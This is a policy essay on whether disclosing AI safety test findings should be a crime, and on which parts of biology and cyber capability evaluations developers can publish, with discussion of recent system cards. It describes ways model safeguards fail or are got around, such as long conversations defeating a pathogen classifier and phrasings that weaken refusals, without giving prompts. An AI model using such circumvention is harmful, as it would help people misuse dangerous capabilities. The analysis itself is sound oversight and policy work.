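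Warren worried that the article could save a medium-sized country trying to build a hydrogen bomb from wasting time on ideas that don't work. In the late 1930s, he noted, a French team had overlooked a basic feature of nuclear chain reactions, and it took about a year for any physicist to notice. He didn't think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement"; building one requires a large industry and a team of capable scientists.

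He also relied on the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would damage press freedom, but a later court could correct that mistake, while wrongly allowing it might help to cause a nuclear war. This reasoning makes a poor general rule because it compares the worst outcome on each side regardless of how likely each is. Someone could connect almost any faulty AI safeguard to a pandemic through enough intermediate steps, so a court that reasoned this way would rarely let anyone write about faulty safeguards.

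Warren's better argument was that people could debate nuclear secrecy without knowing how to build the bomb. If so, removing the technical passages would deprive the public of very little. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, disagreed. He thought publishing the article would itself show that secrecy couldn't keep the country safe.

The secrecy rules also made it harder for the defendants to argue their case. Morland and the editors couldn't attend the closed part of the proceedings because they had refused security clearances, which would have limited what they could say and write afterwards. Their lawyers could attend but weren't allowed to tell their clients what they had heard.

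The injunction didn't last. Others published the information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The case delayed the article by several months and probably brought it far more attention than it would otherwise have received. No higher court decided whether the government could punish a journalist for an article based on public sources.

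During the case, the Federation of American Scientists warned that similar disputes could arise over recombinant DNA, where some methods might be too dangerous to publish even though the policy questions needed public debate. It urged the two sides to settle. Warren offered them a panel of two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a lawyer or retired judge to review the disputed passages one by one. He issued the injunction only after that offer failed.

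### A public-interest defence

A public-interest defence lets someone who has committed the offence avoid conviction by showing that the disclosure did enough good. In 2017 the Law Commission provisionally thought the problems with such a defence outweighed its benefits. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Any reform to the law on official secrets must provide robust protection* (2017) rejected that view and called for a defence for everyone engaged in public-interest journalism, including sources. By 2020 the Commission had changed its position, having concluded that some prosecutions under the 1989 Act might violate the right to freedom of expression.

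Under its proposal, a defendant would have to prove on the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not, that it was in the public interest for the recipient to know the information and that the manner of the disclosure was also in the public interest. An official who released one document about wrongdoing along with thousands of irrelevant ones could fail on the second point. The recipient matters too, because telling a regulator about a weak safeguard is easier to justify than telling everyone on the internet.

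The Commission expected public servants to need the defence only rarely. It wanted them to take their concerns first to a new independent commissioner, who could force organisations to cooperate with an investigation and would decide how much of the result to disclose. Someone who wants to know whether she may legally reveal a secret needs to ask a lawyer, but telling the lawyer could be an offence, so the Commission also recommended authorising some of these conversations if the lawyer had security clearance and suitably secure premises and systems.

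Even with these protections, the person disclosing would take a considerable risk. She would have to decide before knowing how a court would judge the disclosure, and she would bear the burden of proof. The Commission also left it to Parliament to define the public interest. The National Security Act 2023 replaced Britain's older espionage laws but did not add a public-interest defence to the 1989 offences.

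### AI proposals and California's whistleblower law

A limited search of American proposals from 2025 and 2026 found no offence aimed at people who publish AI test results. Such a proposal may still exist, in the United States or elsewhere.

The penalties in these bills tend to fall on developers who fail to cooperate. One bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025 would fine them at least $1 million a day for not complying with a federal evaluation programme. Another Senate bill comes closer to restricting evaluators. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation, it would give researchers subsidised access to a secure test facility at the National Security Agency, with "limits on publication to protect sensitive findings". The effect would depend largely on how the agency enforced those limits. A researcher might publish a finding she thought important enough if she risked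 only losing her access, but probably not if she risked prison.

Ordinary secrecy law may also come to cover more AI evaluations. The lobbying firm ML Strategies reports that a June 2026 executive order uses classified benchmarks to define which advanced models it covers. An evaluator with a security clearance who leaked one of those benchmarks could face prosecution even without a new AI law.

Other proposals would protect people who disclose. The *Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, includes a section to protect AI whistleblowers from retaliation. It also has a section on the "federalization" of state laws about AI development, which might displace California's existing protection.

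California's protection is part of its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers employees of advanced AI developers whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The developer can't punish an employee for making such a report or use a contract to prevent one.

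These limits exclude many people who might discover a problem. The Act protects a developer's own safety staff, but apparently not the staff of an outside evaluator. It also doesn't protect someone who goes to the press. Excluding disclosures to the press may be a sensible compromise if the attorney general's office has staff who can understand a report and act on it, because the information then reaches someone with power without reaching an attacker. If the office does nothing, the Act still doesn't protect an employee who tells the public.

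### Why contracts may not be enough

A confidentiality contract binds only the people who sign it. If an evaluator's employee sends a file of working attacks to a website, the developer can sue the employee, but the contract doesn't bind the website's operator. Trade-secret law can apply to some recipients, but it exists to protect the owner's commercial interests. The people a misused model might hurt aren't party to the contract either, and they can't make the developer enforce it. The developer may prefer not to sue, because a trial would bring more attention to the failure.

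Damages are also a poor remedy for this kind of leak. An employee is unlikely to have enough money to compensate anyone for a serious attack, and nobody can retrieve the file once others have copied it. The Law Commission noted that a person can now disclose terabytes of data in one act, and thought the 1989 Act's maximum of two years in prison was too low for the worst cases. Some of its evidence about the danger was classified, so it published hypothetical examples instead, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how serious the underlying cases were.

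But a criminal conviction doesn't retrieve the file either, so an offence helps only if it deters people beforehand. It is unlikely to deter a foreign spy or someone confident of staying anonymous, and someone who leaks to help a terrorist is probably committing another crime already. A new offence would mainly deter careless employees and conscientious ones. Deterring conscientious employees could make the public less safe. It would be useful to make employees more careful, though better training and access controls might achieve much of that.

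### What an offence could suppress

The 1999 Act provides some evidence of this, since fear of its penalties made many local officials avoid the accident estimates. EPA and the Department of Justice's fact sheet answered a hypothetical local planner's question, "won't I be breaking the law?" A fairly narrow rule confused officials who had government lawyers, so a broader one would probably make researchers at a small evaluator even more cautious.

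Vague wording makes the problem worse. An offence of disclosing anything that "might prejudice" AI security could cover a test score, a complaint about understaffing or a request for other researchers to check a result. A list of protected subjects would be clearer. For example, a U.S. Code provision on unclassified nuclear information specifies "security plans, procedures, and equipment" for the physical protection of nuclear material. Even a list can cover too much, though, because a report that nobody follows a security procedure also reveals something about the procedure.

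Companies could use a disclosure offence to hide negligence, particularly if their own redactions decided what was criminal to disclose. The Homeland Security Act shows how secrecy can affect liability. If a company volunteers protected information to the government in good faith, nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. People may still use the same information if they obtain it independently, and in 2012 Congress made clear that this includes disclosing it under the federal whistleblower law. Without the exception for independently obtained information, a company could make embarrassing facts harder to use in court by reporting them to the government.

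Some disclosures both expose negligence and help attackers. If an Anthropic employee had publicly revealed the gap in the company's classifiers before Anthropic fixed it, people with contractor access would have learned that nothing was blocking them. A private report to a regulator would have been better than a public post. But if the regulator didn't respond, a law that always punished the post would let the company leave the gap open for as long as it chose.

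An offence also needs a rule for facts that are already public. The 1999 Act's exception for published estimates applies only if the plant itself released them, so a leak by someone else doesn't count. The Atomic Energy Act's definition excludes data that the government has declassified, but has no exception for data that a newspaper has printed. It seems unfair to punish someone for repeating what anyone can read, but an insider can add information just by confirming it. If people on a forum claim that a certain trick defeats a safeguard, and an evaluator's employee confirms it, attackers learn which of many rumours is true.

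In the United States, the Constitution would still limit prior restraint whatever Congress did about penalties. To stop a newspaper from publishing an AI test result, the government would have to show something like the "direct, immediate and irreparable" harm that Warren found in the hydrogen bomb article. A bare finding that a safeguard fails would rarely meet that standard. Even so, an editor who expects to be prosecuted after publication may decide not to print the finding.

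### One leak under three rules

Suppose an AI developer hires an outside evaluator to test the classifier that blocks help with dangerous pathogens. The evaluator writes in its report that the classifier misses 40% of harmful requests once a conversation becomes very long. The developer removes this sentence from the public version and promises to fix the problem. Three months later the classifier still fails. Nora, who works for the evaluator, posts the sentence online without any prompts or transcripts.

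If only a confidentiality contract applies, Nora has probably broken it, whether or not her post hurts anyone. She won't go to prison, but she may lose her job, and the evaluator may lose its access to the developer's models, which could frighten other evaluators more than a lawsuit would. The developer could sue for damages, though it would have to show what the post cost it, and a court might be reluctant to enforce a promise to conceal a public danger. A reporter, who hasn't signed anything, is free to repeat the sentence. California's AI whistleblower law wouldn't help Nora, because she doesn't work for the developer and she told the public. If she had been on the developer's safety staff and had told the attorney general about a danger serious enough to meet the law's test, the contract couldn't have stopped her.

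Suppose the law makes it a crime to disclose a protected finding if the disclosure is likely to cause serious harm. The prosecutor would have to show that Nora's post made an attack more likely. He could argue that attackers now know to try long conversations. Nora could reply that people had recommended the same trick on public forums for months, and that knowing it doesn't teach anyone how to grow a virus. A conviction looks unlikely on these facts. It would be much easier to convict her if she had posted the 50 prompts that worked best.

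The result might also depend on what the court counts as harm. The developer might do nothing for three months, then repair the classifier two days after the post. If the only test is whether the post helped attackers, the court could convict Nora even though she made people safer overall. If the test is the post's net effect, the quick repair counts in her favour. A drafter would need to specify which test applies.

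The prosecutor has a much simpler case if the offence doesn't require likely harm. He only has to prove that the law applied to Nora, the sentence was protected, and she knowingly disclosed it. If the developer's redaction is what made the sentence protected, the developer has in effect decided that revealing its own failure is a crime. It wouldn't matter that the trick was already on public forums, that the developer had broken its promise, or that her post led to the repair.

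The Law Commission's public-interest defence would give her a chance even then. She could argue that the public needed to know about a failure the developer had left unfixed for three months, and that she had revealed one sentence and none of the prompts. Her case would be stronger if she had first reported the failure to someone who could order a repair. But she would have to prove all this at her own trial, and an employee who wasn't sure of winning might reasonably decide to say nothing.

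## Which parts of a dangerous-capability evaluation can be published?

Nora's one sentence would have helped an attacker much less than the 50 prompts behind it, although both came from the same test. Most dangerous-capability evaluations contain both kinds of material, so a developer can often publish enough for critics to judge a test while withholding what would help someone misuse the model. The groups that have proposed rules for what to publish agree about most parts of a test. They disagree mainly about how much to disclose of the testers' efforts to get a high score and the developer's interpretation of the result.

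### What each part tells readers and attackers

The research question is what the testers want to find out, such as whether a model can help a beginner solve problems in a virology laboratory. Readers need to know the question to judge whether the test fits the danger, and knowing it gives an attacker almost no help.

The threat model is more sensitive. Readers need it to judge how much a result matters, but a full threat model would help someone plan an attack, because it sets out the steps and where people usually fail. A sentence about the attacker's skills and resources gives readers most of what they need.

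The task set is the whole collection of questions or exercises. In biology, a long list of hard questions with correct answers could serve as teaching material, and later models might train on it. Readers can manage without the list if they know how many questions there were, who wrote them, what form the answers took and how the testers marked them. These details can change the meaning of a score, and knowing the answer format doesn't help an attacker. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe how OpenAI gave o1 and the newer o3 a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct answer to pick per question. Both scored 59%. SecureBio later gave them the version it recommends, in which a model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Someone who saw only the first result would have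 thought the newer model was no better at virology.

A sample task shows readers how hard the test is and whether a model has to recall a fact or work out a plan. Reed and colleagues couldn't tell whether one developer's private set of 33 bioweapons questions required recall or planning. Testers can usually remove a hazardous name from the task without hiding how hard it is.

The human baseline is how well people do on the same test. A model's score of 60% is more worrying if experts score 30% than if they score 90%. Readers also need to know who the experts were, how long they had and whether they had a reason to try hard, because unmotivated experts score lower and make the model look more dangerous than it is. Publishing the baseline makes attackers slightly more interested in a model that beats the experts, but it doesn't help them use it.

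Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability. It can include careful prompts, tools such as web search, repeated attempts and extra training. If a developer says nothing about elicitation, readers can't tell whether a low score means the model lacks the ability or the testers didn't try hard enough. But a full description may teach attackers and competitors how to get more out of the model.

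Most readers look for the score, and an attacker can use it to compare models. The score needs a margin of error. ISED, the Canadian department, gives the example of a model answering 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of scores to expect with other questions of the same kind, runs from 74% to 89%. A second model that scores 87 may therefore be no better.

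Readers who don't know a test's limitations will probably read too much into the score. A developer might state, for example, that the questions test knowledge and not skill with laboratory equipment. ISED also wants evaluators to declare any ties to the company whose model they tested. Neither disclosure helps an attacker much, so security is a poor reason to omit them.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

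The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) covers only tests in biology and sorts the parts of an evaluation by who should see them. Tier 1, which is for the public, includes the research question, the field of biology, an outline of the methods, the participants' backgrounds, the models tested, example tasks, how the testers calculated the results, the main findings and the limitations.

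Tier 2 is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other AI developers. These recipients can also see full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results and a general account of the elicitation. The Frontier Model Forum runs such a network. According to its *Information Sharing* page, it announced an information-sharing agreement ten days after it published the tiers.

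Tier 3 is for those responsible for dealing with the risk, usually the developer and sometimes a government agency. It contains specific weaknesses in a model, the training data that made the model better at a biology test, and private test sets. The Forum would allow wider sharing of a weakness after the developer has fixed it or after a preset time, such as 12 months. A statement that some model can be exploited could go to Tier 2 immediately if it left out the model's name and the method. Nora's sentence revealed that the method used a long conversation, so it would probably have stayed in Tier 3. Under a 12-month rule, she would have had to wait another nine months, but the public would eventually have learned of the failure.

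The Forum marks several items with an asterisk because their tier can depend on the results. For example, a report should normally say which models the testers used, but the Forum advises against naming one with a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. Elsewhere, it says a report should name a model that is already public, so that outside security experts can help. This advice conflicts when a public model has such a weakness.

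According to a footnote, many experts wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods. The Frontier Model Forum defaults to caution, so without enough consensus it left these methods out of Tier 1, the public tier. It suggested that developers might instead publish the number of hours they spent on elicitation, or general principles such as letting the model use tools.

Splitting the item might have settled some of this. The number of attempts per question and the length of the answers are ordinary settings that any capable user would try. An attacker learns very little from them, and readers can't interpret a low score without them. A prompt that reliably improves answers about dangerous biology would be more useful to an attacker.

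The Forum's advice to keep the detailed methods of uplift studies within trusted networks or entirely private also seems too broad. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) openly describes a design for such a study without including anything about how to carry out an attack. Non-experts write attack plans over two days, and the testers compare plans written with the model's help with plans written without it. One group works alone on the first day and uses the model on the second, so that the testers can see how much it improves an existing plan. From this description, a critic can see that the second day's plans might be better partly because people had longer to think.

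The Frontier Model Forum called its tiers preliminary and expected to revise them. Its *Publications* page lists several later briefs on biology but no new version of the tiers.

### What STREAM asks for

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests. They consulted 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard's 28 criteria cover six subjects: the threat, how the testers built and marked the test, elicitation, the model's performance, the human or other baseline, and what the developer concluded.

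Each criterion has a minimum and a fuller requirement. For the sample task, a developer must publish at least one question and an answer, and to meet the criterion fully, must also say whether the question is typical of the test. A report scores one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting only the minimum, and nothing otherwise. McCaslin and colleagues think a report gives outsiders enough to scrutinise only if it fully meets every criterion that applies to it.

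One of STREAM's two ways of handling hazardous detail is partial redaction. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate it with an invented question about modifying a pathogen, in which they redact the pathogen's name, the trait and the laboratory steps. Readers can still learn a good deal about what the test demands, because they can see what kinds of information the answer had to contain, roughly how long the missing passages were, and that the question was of about average difficulty.

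The other is attestation, for details that the developer can't publish even in part. The developer shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement about them in its report. If testers used a secret technique to get past a model's refusals, for example, the body could confirm that they had made a serious attempt. Readers then have to trust the body's judgement, but they have more to go on than the developer's word.

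The Forum publishes a little and sends the rest to experts, while STREAM starts from full publication and removes what is dangerous. STREAM therefore calls for more public detail than the Forum, including an account of elicitation that covers the tools, the limits on time and length, the number of attempts and, if possible, example prompts. The developer can leave out sensitive parts if it supplies an attestation.

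The other area is interpretation, most of which the Forum puts in Tier 2. Under STREAM, a developer has to say which scores would suggest that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether it chose those scores before the test. It also has to say what evidence would have changed its conclusion, how long its staff had to consider the results before release, and whether any of them disagreed. It's hard to see how an attacker could use the knowledge that a safety team had only four days to review the results, or that three of its eight members disagreed. Such facts are more likely to embarrass a company than to endanger anyone, so the case for publishing them is strong.

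A STREAM score measures how well a test is reported, not whether the test was good or the model is safe. A developer could get full marks for perfectly describing a useless test, though readers would then be able to see that it was useless. The standard also doesn't fully cover uplift studies or red-teaming. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends using STREAM to compare companies and including in each report the strongest arguments against its own conclusions.

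The Canadian guidance starts closer to STREAM but has a wide exception. ISED sensibly suggests that evaluators who can't share a dangerous data set should explain how they made and checked it, and perhaps write artificial examples to illustrate it. But when a test involves getting past safeguards, ISED tells evaluators to withhold from the public every feature that "could assist malicious actors". Read literally, this exception could override ISED's default of maximum transparency, because almost any detail could help a malicious actor.

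### Results with and without safeguards

A model with extensive knowledge of chemical weapons that reliably refuses to discuss them may score the same as a model with none. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should test models with and without safeguards and report both results. The results without safeguards show what an attacker could get by stealing the model or defeating its safeguards, while the results with them show how well the safeguards work.

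They work through the four possible combinations:

| | Usually refuses dangerous requests | Often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Lacks dangerous abilities** | Probably safe to release, even as downloadable weights | Perhaps safe to release, but the next model needs better safeguards |
| **Has dangerous abilities** | Perhaps safe to offer online, if the company protects the weights | Not safe to release in any form until the safeguards improve |

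To show that both results matter, Bowen and colleagues tested four models from 2024 on chemistry. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated knowledge with multiple-choice questions that the models hardly ever refused. They then had an AI model rewrite the questions as open requests and kept 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both got 70–75% of the knowledge questions right, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with 10–15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also complied with 10–15%, but got only 55% of the knowledge questions right. The knowledge scores alone would therefore make GPT-4o and o1 look equally worrying, and the refusal rates alone would make o1 look much like Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

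Bowen and colleagues describe this as a demonstration, not a serious safety assessment. A later summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), sets limits of 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance, which it calls arbitrary. If the accuracy limit were 80%, none of the four models would count as dangerous.

Bowen and colleagues answer two objections to the proposal. The first is that one good argument for safety should be enough, so a developer that has shown its model can't help anyone make a weapon needn't also check whether the model refuses to try. They reply that the developer will need working safeguards for its next, more capable model, and should find out now whether it has them. The second objection is that creating an unprotected version of the model is dangerous because someone might steal it. They accept this, but think tight security can deal with it.

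The score without safeguards may also be too low. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 sometimes did better on chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them. They suggest that training a model never to refuse can damage its abilities. Readers can notice this if the developer reports both scores.

An attacker who reads both results learns which model is worth attacking and how hard it may be. This helps him most when the model is capable and badly protected (the bottom right corner of the table). In that case, the developer should repair the safeguards before publishing the details, and preferably before releasing the model. Bowen and colleagues set a lower minimum for cases in which the exact figures are too sensitive to publish. The developer tells the public only whether the model crossed a threshold, and gives the methods and scores to a government institute,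 which writes a public summary. The Forum also recommends publishing the level of risk both with and without safeguards, so the two proposals largely agree on this point.

### An invented virology test

Suppose a developer tests a new model with 150 written questions about problems in a virus laboratory. Twenty virologists take the same test and average 30%. Without safeguards the model answers 78 questions correctly, or 52%. With safeguards it refuses 135 questions and gets 9 right, or 6%. During the test, the staff also discover a way of phrasing requests that makes the refusals less reliable. The Forum's tiers would divide the material roughly like this:

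| Part | The public sees | Trusted experts also see | The developer keeps private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research question | Can the model help someone with a biology degree solve problems in a virus laboratory? | | |
| Threat model | One person with basic training and little money | The steps of an attack and where beginners fail | Details of the most severe scenarios |
| Task set | 150 written questions by five virologists | How the authors chose the topics | The questions and answers |
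| Sample task | One question without the virus's name | The full question, if it is not too hazardous | |
| Human baseline | 20 virologists averaged 30% | | |
| Elicitation | 200 hours of work; the model could search the web | A general account of the tools and prompts | Data used for extra training |
| Score without safeguards | 52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 44–60% | Scores by topic | |
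| Result with safeguards | 90% refused, 6% correct | That an unnamed model has a weakness | The phrasing that weakens the refusals |
| Limitations | The test involved no laboratory work | Which steps of the attack the questions miss | |

A sample question might read: "A test for [name removed] finds nothing in a sample that should contain it, although the control sample works. What should the student check first?" This shows readers that the questions test practical problem-solving rather than recall of definitions, without giving an attacker anything useful.

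A critic can work out from the public column that the model outperformed the virologists by more than chance would explain, and that most of the protection comes from refusals. She might ask whether 200 hours is a serious effort, or whether written answers are good evidence of laboratory skill. But only someone in the trusted network could check whether the questions match the hardest steps of an attack.

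Under STREAM, a developer would publish several more details. It would state, for instance, that it allowed five attempts per question, that it had decided beforehand to treat any score above 30% as a warning, and that two team members thought the final risk rating was too low. It would also have to describe the safeguards and how hard the testers tried to get round them.

It is harder to decide whether to publish scores by topic. Suppose the model scored 90% on one technique that most beginners can't get past, and much less on everything else. An attacker who saw that score would know exactly where the model could help him. But publishing only the average of 52% would make the model look less useful to him than it is. The developer could base its public risk rating on all the results, including the private ones, and say so. Readers would then know that the danger was greater than the average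 suggests, without learning which technique the model was good at.

### What silence tells a reader

When a developer publishes details after reassuring results and withholds them after worrying ones, readers can learn something about the results from missing details. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model crossed a danger threshold. She believes that this developer withholds a test's details 90% of the time when a model has crossed the threshold and 10% of the time when it hasn't. If the report omits the details, her estimate should rise from 20% to about 69%.

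Imagine 100 such models. Twenty crossed the threshold, and the developer is silent about 18 of them. Eighty didn't, and it is silent about 8 of those. That makes 26 silent reports, of which 18 concern models that crossed. The reader should now put the probability at 18/26, or about 69%. The same calculation written as a formula is

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

If the developer had published the details, her estimate would have fallen to about 3%, since only 2 of the 74 reports that published the details concern models that crossed the capability threshold.

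An attacker can do the same calculation, so silence reveals some of what the developer was trying to hide. The public learns that something may be wrong but cannot check what. This suspicion can also be unfair, because in 8 of the 26 silent cases the model was below the threshold, and the developer may have had an innocent reason for saying nothing.

The Forum's advice makes this kind of inference easier because how much a developer publishes depends on the results. Its brief reports that some experts think a developer should be more open when it claims that a model lacks an ability, because outsiders need to check the claim and there is less dangerous information to reveal. When a model has crossed a threshold, the developer may decide to publish little more than the overall level of risk. Each piece of advice is reasonable for a single report, but someone who reads many reports will learn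 to treat missing detail as a sign that a model has crossed a threshold.

The harm is smaller if the developer does publish the level of risk, as the Forum recommends, because readers then already know that the model crossed the threshold and learn nothing more about that from the missing details. The omission may still reveal something else. If a company always names the models it tested and then leaves the names out of one report, people will suspect that one of those models has a serious weakness, and if the company has only three models on the market, they have few to consider.

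The 69% depends heavily on how often the developer is silent for ordinary reasons. If it withholds details 60% of the time even when a model is below the threshold, silence raises the estimate only from 20% to about 27%. Ordinary silence is very common. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* describes Evaluation Cards, a collection of published AI test results that records which details each report leaves out. *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, also from the coalition, reports that 78% of the results lack at least one detail of the test's set-up, most often the permitted length of the output. The collection covers AI tests in general, so most of these omissions probably have nothing to do with danger. A missing elicitation setting is therefore weak evidence that a developer is hiding something, while a missing score is much stronger evidence if the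 developer has always published that score before.

### Fixing the format before the test

The most direct remedy is for the developer to decide what to publish before it knows the results. If it always publishes the overall score and never publishes scores by topic, readers can't infer anything about a particular model from the missing topic scores. In the example of the 100 models, the reader's estimate stays at 20% if the developer withholds the same details every time. If the developer also always reports whether each model crossed the threshold, the reader doesn't need to guess.

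A fixed format requires the developer to withhold some harmless details, because if it released them whenever they were harmless, withholding them would signal a dangerous result. It therefore makes sense for the format to keep the list of private items short and make public everything that is safe to release whatever the result, such as the number of questions, the answer format, the baseline and the limitations. STREAM includes a three-page template that could serve as a starting point.

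The format also won't suit every finding. The Forum notes that even a high-level finding may be too sensitive to publish if it confirms a specific new biological threat. A developer needs a way to depart from the format in such cases, but if it can do so freely, readers will again have to guess why information is missing. The developer could agree beforehand to get an outside body's approval for any departure and to announce each one. The announcement would still reveal something, but less than an unexplained gap would, because readers would know that someone other than the developer had found the reason convincing.

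A developer can also change its interpretation of a score after seeing it, a problem that pre-registration addresses. In STREAM's invented example, the developer tells the British and American government institutes before testing that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is an uplift of 30 percentage points or more for novices, and another is that red-teamers get past the safeguards at least 40% of the time. McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer change its mind if it said so openly. Reed and colleagues suggest a weaker version for companies that prefer to weigh all the evidence together, in which a company would publish the kinds of results that would worry it without promising to follow a rule.

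Registering a test with an outside body also makes the test harder to hide. Readers may notice a blank space in a familiar table, but they can't notice that a study is missing if they never heard of it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that funders of uplift studies require researchers to register the studies in advance and deposit the data in a secure repository. It also proposes that government AI institutes keep secure registries of evaluation results. An official could then compare the registered studies with the published ones and ask what happened to the rest. This would work for studies that depend on outside funding, but a developer that pays for its own tests could still run one without registering it.

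A developer can also give a reason for each omission, such as "we don't publish our prompts because competitors could use them", so that readers don't have to guess. A company could give a false reason, but that is riskier than saying nothing, particularly if an outside body has seen the full version.

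## What do system cards and risk reports leave out?

System cards and risk reports don't follow a fixed format, so readers often have to guess why something is missing. The developer may have cut a passage and said so (a marked redaction), or left out information it has without saying so (an unmarked omission). It's also possible that nobody ran the test, so there is no result.

### What readers can infer from a gap

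Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists appendix 7.7 in its contents only as "[Appendix redacted]". The appendices on either side cover levels of protection for Anthropic's models and the security of their weights. The missing one is probably about protection too, though that is a guess. Readers can't tell how long it was, because the placeholder takes up less than a page, but they know that it exists, and a regulator could ask for it by number. METR explained in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it read a version with five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public one, so readers also know that someone outside the company has seen some of the missing text.

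An omission is harder to notice when it isn't marked. METR could tell that the February report had dropped the word "modest" from its account of the staff survey only because METR had the questionnaire. Readers without that access can compare a document with the previous one, with an outside evaluator's report, or with something the company admits later. If they find a difference, they still have to work out whether the company hid something or edited carelessly.

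If a system card gives no result for a test and doesn't say why, the public usually can't tell whether the developer withheld the result or never ran the test. Suppose a card has no result on whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent. If the developer ran the test, it knows roughly how large the danger is and may have strengthened its safeguards, and a regulator could demand the result. If it never ran the test, nobody knows how large the danger is, and a regulator would have no result to demand.

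A developer could clear up most of this confusion by listing the dangers it considered and marking the test for each as published, withheld or not run. Marking a test "not run" might show an attacker what the developer hasn't checked, but it would also let the public press for the test. The developer could run the most important missing tests before publishing the list.

### The newest cards from OpenAI and Anthropic

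OpenAI and Anthropic released their newest models about a week apart, which makes their cards easier to compare. Anthropic announced two models on 9 November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 card on 17 November. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Google's recent models include Gemini 4 Neon, which PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* ranks first on legal and tax benchmarks. A limited search found no model card for it, though Google may well have published one.

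The table shows what the companies and people who have written about the cards report about each set of tests. A dash means none of them mentions the item, but the card may still contain it.

| | GPT-6.2, biology | Mythos 5.2, biology | GPT-6.2, cyber | Mythos 5.2, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scores** | Slightly down on tests for the High level, slightly up on tests for the Critical level | No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Rated Critical | Found 89.6% of 1,829 known flaws |
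| **Baseline** | Earlier models | Graders' estimate of the time needed without the model | — | Opus 5.5 found 81.3% |
| **Sample tasks** | Descriptions, such as modifying the DNA of three harmless organisms | Two scenarios, on viruses that infect bacteria and on rare earths | An example of a flaw the model exploited | The flaws were already public |
| **Elicitation** | One exercise used simple prompts on a version without safeguards | Teams used the model and reported problems with the tools | — | — |
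| **Reason for omissions** | Given for one exercise | — | Disclosure of new flaws still under way | — |

In biology, Anthropic asked teams to write reports with Mythos 5.2's help. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the graders' estimate that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants in each scenario, 13 in one and 14 in the other said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model.

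These effects look large, but they rest on people's opinions of what would have happened without the model. A control group working without it would have provided a better baseline. Anthropic also disclosed reasons to read the results cautiously in either direction. The model overestimated how original its ideas were, which would mislead a team that trusted it. The teams also had significant trouble with the software they used to access the model, and they might have written better reports if it had worked more smoothly.

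OpenAI introduced several new biology tests. In EUREKA-Bench, one of those Turner describes, a model has to invent methods for predicting, for example, how stable a protein will be. OpenAI grades each method's accuracy and novelty separately, so an original method that doesn't work could score high on novelty and low on accuracy. OpenAI calls the test exploratory and includes it because open-ended creativity might lead a model to dangerous research that is hard to anticipate.

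### A withheld exercise with a published verdict

OpenAI withheld most of the findings from one biology exercise and explained why. It invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to extract sensitive, non-public information about biological threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that had no safeguards. The experts used short, open-ended prompts, as a non-specialist looking for a dangerous idea might. They worked in a secure environment and shared no details outside the testing group.

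OpenAI explained that publishing specific findings could draw attention to harmful biological insights, which is a plausible attention hazard. It did quote the experts' overall conclusion that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. Readers therefore know who did the test, roughly how, what they concluded and why OpenAI withheld the rest.

Readers can't check the experts' verdict, though. Two people are a small panel, and the simple prompts reveal little about what a skilled biologist could get from the model. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it would have quoted an alarming verdict. Still, publishing the full findings could be risky even if the model's ideas were poor, because a mostly useless list could contain one dangerous item, and the experts' notes on why the other ideas fail might help someone improve them.

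SecureBio found a different problem, which OpenAI fixed before launch. One of SecureBio's tests measures whether a model will help someone get past DNA synthesis companies' screening. An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, running without the separate biological classifiers, refused only 2.1% of the requests. Earlier pre-release models had refused all of them under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full safeguards had refused every request throughout.

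If a developer published only the refusal rates at launch, readers would see 100% and not know that one layer of protection had almost disappeared a few weeks earlier. The failure still matters after the repair because it could return in the next model. SecureBio published its summary on 2 December, 15 days after the launch. By then OpenAI had replaced the variant, so the old figure was of little use to an attacker.

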